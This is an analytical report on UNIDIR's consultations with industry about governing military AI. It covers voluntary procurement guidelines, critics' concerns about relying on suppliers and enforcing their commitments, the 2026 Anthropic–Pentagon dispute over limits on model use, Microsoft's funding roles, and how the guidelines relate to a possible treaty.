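UNIDIR has produced plenty of outputs, such as meetings, policy briefs and drafts. An effect would be a company changing its testing, a defence ministry adding a clause to a contract, or a government changing its position in negotiations. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), which UNIDIR presented in A Coruña, is an output that reports on regional consultations. Its data on which kinds of assurance matter most to states when they buy different military AI systems could help a supplier decide what to test.

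The 2024 brief's call for procurement guidelines and norms for companies led to the industry framework, which is an attempt to supply both.

The ICRC's *Collaboration without over reliance* (2026), a post on its law blog, discusses how to make military AI "lawful by design", meaning that developers consider the law of war while they design a system. It gives UNIDIR's initiative as an example of holding industry to certain standards, alongside legal reviews during design and attempts to program legal rules into the software. It also lists the threshold for classifying something as a target among the choices that companies make. The post is some evidence that specialists outside UNIDIR have noticed the project, but it does not show whether any company has met such a standard.

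The General Assembly supported a "multi-stakeholder approach" in December 2024, nine months after the Bellagio meeting. RAISE may have helped to spread the idea, but it did not originate it. In July 2023, António Guterres had already called for industry, academia and civil society to help develop norms on military AI, and Afina and Persi Paoli quote him in their brief.

A member of the Norwegian pension fund's ethics council publicly credited Geiss's work for the fund's ban on investing in certain autonomous weapons. No company or defence ministry appears to have publicly credited RAISE or the conferences in a similar way. Some may have changed their practices quietly, but this would be hard to detect because the meetings are closed and their members are not listed.

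It is too early to expect evidence that the industry framework has had an effect, because UNIDIR has not yet published the guidelines for companies to follow. RAISE has been running for almost three years, so its lack of a documented effect matters more.

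## What are the limits of the approach, and what do critics say?

UNIDIR's approach has two serious weaknesses. Its guidelines for companies will have no force unless governments write them into contracts, and a government that dislikes a company's limits can often buy from someone else.

No one appears to have published a direct criticism of Geiss. The closest to a public reply came from Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, who spoke at the same Tsinghua event. Yang reported Zhou's view that China and the United States should lead the rule-making rather than wait for Europe. That fits Geiss's wish for a moratorium between the two countries, but it gives companies and most other states little role.

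Some of UNIDIR's named supporters are also its partners. Michael Karimian of Microsoft and Jingjie He, who both supported wider participation at the June 2025 workshop, belong to RAISE. Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) mention UNIDIR's industry framework, but only as an example. Other writers criticize the power of technology companies or the slow pace of weapons talks, so their arguments apply to UNIDIR only indirectly.

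### Relying too much on suppliers

In their May 2026 post on the ICRC's law blog, Bruun and Goussac support making military AI "lawful by design" and want states to work closely with industry. But they worry that a state will trust its supplier to deliver a lawful system and neglect its own checks.

The first limit is that companies may not know international humanitarian law (IHL). Bruun and Goussac looked at the websites and job pages of established arms manufacturers, such as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, and of newer firms, such as Palantir, Anduril, Helsing and Anthropic, and found few references to IHL. Some companies, such as Thales and Microsoft, present themselves as "responsible" or "ethical" but do not mention complying with IHL as part of this.

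Websites are weak evidence, since a large arms manufacturer may employ lawyers without saying so. Recruitment pages are somewhat better evidence, because a company that wanted such lawyers would probably advertise for them. Palantir, Helsing and Microsoft sent speakers to UNIDIR's 2026 conference, so any gap in expertise probably extends to companies UNIDIR works with.

Bruun and Goussac accept that companies might hire more experts if states asked for them, but doubt that every start-up could afford to. Shared guidelines could help small companies most, since each could follow them without hiring a specialist. UNIDIR's partner in the project, OHCHR, specialises in human rights law, so the drafters would also need advice on the law of war, perhaps from the ICRC.

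The second warning is that good design cannot guarantee lawful use. A system with legal safeguards can still contribute to a violation if an army uses it in conditions it was not built for, or if its operators do not understand its limits.

In the invented vehicle example, much can depend on where an army uses the program. At the strict threshold, the program finds 70% of military vehicles and wrongly flags about 0.2% of civilian ones. Suppose both error rates stay the same, but an army uses it where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, rather than 50.

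| Military vehicles (of 1,000) | Threshold | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Civilian share of all flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Strict | 35 | 2 | 2 of 37, about 5% |
| 10 | Strict | 7 | 2 | 2 of 9, about 22% |
| 50 | Loose | 45 | 19 | 19 of 64, about 30% |
| 10 | Loose | 9 | 20 | 20 of 29, about 69% |

The civilian share at the strict threshold rises from 5% to 22% with no change in the design, because there are far fewer military vehicles to find and slightly more civilian ones to flag by mistake. The same could happen in one place during a war, as an army destroys enemy vehicles and keeps using the program to look for the rest.

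A supplier's promise of a 5% civilian share would therefore apply only to a particular battlefield. The supplier would do better to disclose how often the program misses military vehicles and how often it wrongly flags civilian ones. The army would then have to estimate how many military vehicles are present, which the supplier usually cannot do. Even then, the calculated civilian share could be too low, because the error rates may rise in unfamiliar terrain.

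The third warning is that the law of war applies primarily to states, which must be able to check what suppliers tell them. Bruun and Goussac suggest independent testing, legal reviews, and contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose information relevant to that law.

UNIDIR agrees that legal responsibility stays with the states and individuals who decide to buy, deploy and use AI, as Afina and Mannsperger write. The harder problem is whether states have the necessary expertise and control. Afina and Mannsperger report that Singapore wants states to assess AI using knowledge they have developed themselves rather than outside conclusions. They also describe a Dutch concern that a defence ministry has less control when private technology companies own most of the critical infrastructure. AFP's *Defence, AI, high tech* (2026) likewise describes armed forces' reliance on private companies as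 a risk to sovereignty. If wealthy states with advanced technology have these concerns, poorer ones will struggle to test a supplier's product independently. UNIDIR's training for governments may help more with this than its work with companies.

Bruun and Goussac attribute the danger of over-reliance to an agenda that emphasises design but has so far left industry's responsibilities undefined. UNIDIR's framework is an attempt to define those responsibilities, so it partly addresses their objection. But vague guidelines could make the problem worse. A supplier could advertise that it follows UN guidelines, and an inexperienced buyer might take that as evidence that the product is lawful.

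### Enforcing voluntary guidelines

A company can help write the framework and then ignore it, because the guidelines will be voluntary and contributors accept no commitments. Other laws may not make up for this. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European AI company that refuses a military use can therefore rely only on its contract.

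The best reply is that contracts could also make the guidelines enforceable without a treaty. UNIDIR wants the framework to clarify what responsible procurement looks like. A defence ministry could require the supplier of the vehicle program to disclose both error rates, repeat its tests after every update and let independent auditors examine the software. If the supplier refused, the ministry could withhold payment or cancel the order.

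However, a contract mainly protects the parties who sign it. If an army prefers the loose threshold because it yields more targets, the supplier has little reason to object, and the people in the civilian vehicles have no say. The public may never see the terms.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, raised another difficulty at UNIDIR's 2025 conference. According to Afina and Mannsperger, his government thinks that buying a product and adding safeguards afterwards is not enough to create a culture of responsible use. It prefers to develop technology with foreign partners, share the intellectual property and let each side see what the other is doing. That may work for a state with money and expertise to offer, but an army buying finished software will seldom have enough influence to insist on these terms.

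Checking compliance across borders is harder still. David Sully of Advai, who told Maigné he was a "big supporter of regulation", called international policing "the bit nobody wants to address". Joon Baek of Columbia University gave some of the reasons at the same conference. A weapon that seems intelligent may not use AI, and a state with suitable hardware may not have deployed AI on it. Inspectors could learn more from the software, but the leading AI states are not open enough with each other to allow that.

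Baek considered computer chips the most practical thing to monitor, because few companies make them and they carry serial numbers. But counting chips would not show whether an army had switched the vehicle program from the strict threshold to the loose one. A treaty would face the same difficulty, which a buyer with a contractual right to inspect the software partly avoids.

### When the customer rejects a company's limits

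In 2026, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company can keep its own limits on how its models are used when a government demands otherwise. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Constantin, the Pentagon wanted to use the software for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that US law permits domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Kelley reported in August that a California judge had found this to be "unlawful retaliation" (*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). But in September, an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes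 to one in a separate case about a different rule (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon said that it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September.

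Anthropic kept its limits but lost most of that work, and the limits do not bind whichever supplier replaces it. This is a good argument for industry-wide standards, since the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives if every major supplier refused the same uses. If the standards are voluntary, though, each competitor has a reason to stay out and take the contract. The September ruling could also discourage safeguards in the software. The majority opinion held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorised by contract. A supplier that wants to restrict how an army uses its product would therefore be wise to write the restriction into the contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment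 for refusing Pentagon demands. The government's position also has some merit, because a supplier that can block lawful military operations holds a power that voters did not give it. Civilians need the protection of rules that bind the state, since a company's policy can stop applying when its contract ends.

### Microsoft's overlapping roles

Microsoft helps pay for UNIDIR's work on AI and is helping to write guidelines that would apply to its own business. It has several roles:

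- **Funder:** Microsoft supports UNIDIR's security and technology programme. In February 2026, Afina listed it beside Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. A June list of funders for work on AI and autonomy included South Korea, but not Czechia or Norway.
- **Partner and member:** It launched RAISE with UNIDIR and employs two of the group's publicly listed members.
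- **Conference sponsor:** UNIDIR named Microsoft as co-sponsor of the 2026 conference. Karimian spoke there and in 2025, when he also helped review proposals for presentations, in an independent capacity.
- **Contributor:** It is one of three named contributors to the industry framework.

Advai also has more than one role. It supported the 2025 conference financially or in kind, its chief executive spoke there, and it belongs to RAISE. It evaluates AI for defence customers, so it could gain business if guidelines called for more independent testing. Its advice may still be sound, and Bruun and Goussac also recommend independent testing.

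UNIDIR is unlikely to depend on Microsoft alone. According to UNIDIR's *Funding and support*, the institute received $12 million from 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A company's funding could still matter more to the AI programme than to the institute as a whole. Governments also have an interest in the guidelines, since their armies buy the products the guidelines will cover.

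There is no public evidence that Microsoft has used its position to weaken a UNIDIR text. Subtler influence, such as staff avoiding a topic that might embarrass a funder, would be hard to detect. UNIDIR discloses these relationships and has published some uncomfortable remarks about industry. Afina and Mannsperger's report, from a programme that Microsoft helps fund, describes profitability as "a governing consideration" for companies and says that incentives partly determine the values in AI systems. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI had similarly told the conference that his company also looks for profit. But the report also presents governance as a basis for security rather than a "brake on capability", a view that is convenient for companies, though many governments share it.

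Microsoft's own dealings with armed forces have attracted criticism. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admonished for role in facilitating Gaza genocide* reports that six civil society groups wrote to the company in September 2025, urging it to end any involvement in Israeli abuses against Palestinians. Microsoft had already suspended services to an Israeli military unit alleged to have used its cloud service for mass surveillance and lethal force. This shows that a supplier can act against a military customer, at least under public pressure. Microsoft's advice is useful because it has made such a decision, but it also has a strong interest in how the guidelines define its responsibilities.

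Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, told a UN side event that small groups of coders write the algorithms on instructions from an even smaller group of decision-makers (*Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI*, 2025). If the companies that build these systems also dominate the drafting of guidelines, their decision-makers gain influence over the standards by which others judge their products.

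UNIDIR responds that civil society, academia and governments will help develop the framework, but the only contributors named so far are two companies and a defence technology foundation. Publishing drafts, with a record of who asked for which changes, would let outsiders judge whether companies had too much influence, but it might put off some of the contributors who prefer to remain unnamed.

### Guidelines and the prospects for a treaty

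Campaigners who want a treaty have reason to be suspicious of anything that makes it easier for states to delay one. After the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, ABC News reported that Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states were content to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". Both comments were criticisms of states and did not concern UNIDIR or its work with companies.

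Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) is closer to a criticism of the general approach. After India's AI summit, the civil society group was uneasy about the technology industry's enthusiasm for words like "responsible" and "accountable", and about how close the host government seemed to the companies. The same concern could apply to UNIDIR's framework. Governments might cite the guidelines as proof that they are dealing with military AI, and companies might use them to look respectable without accepting an enforceable duty.

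It is hard to blame UNIDIR for the delay so far. States had been discussing autonomous weapons for about a decade when RAISE began in 2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations in November. The United States voted against even a non-binding resolution on military AI in 2025, and neither government needed voluntary guidelines as an excuse for its position.

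The guidelines could also cover many systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out, such as the vehicle program, which only advises an officer who makes the final decision. Even if states banned weapons that attack without human control, armies would still need standards for how to test programs like this one.

Supporters of a treaty can also work with industry. António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026, and he has called for industry to help develop norms. At UNIDIR's 2025 conference, Peggy Hicks of OHCHR referred to his call for a binding ban, and her office later became UNIDIR's partner in the industry framework. In 2015, Geiss urged Germany to seek a ban, though he now considers a broader convention unrealistic.

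The risk that UNIDIR's guidelines will displace binding rules could grow before 2028, when states are due to finish their work on an autonomous weapons instrument. If UNIDIR publishes the guidelines before then, a government that opposes binding rules could offer the guidelines as a substitute. UNIDIR could make this harder by stating in the text that the guidelines supplement the law and do not replace a treaty.

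Such a government might also reject the guidelines. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Diplomatic Academy argued at the 2025 conference that states left out of negotiations keep both the incentive and the standing to contest the result. He was discussing forums with limited membership, but his point also applies to guidelines whose named contributors come from the United States and Japan. Russia or China could dismiss them as other countries' rules, which would be harder to do with a treaty they had negotiated themselves.
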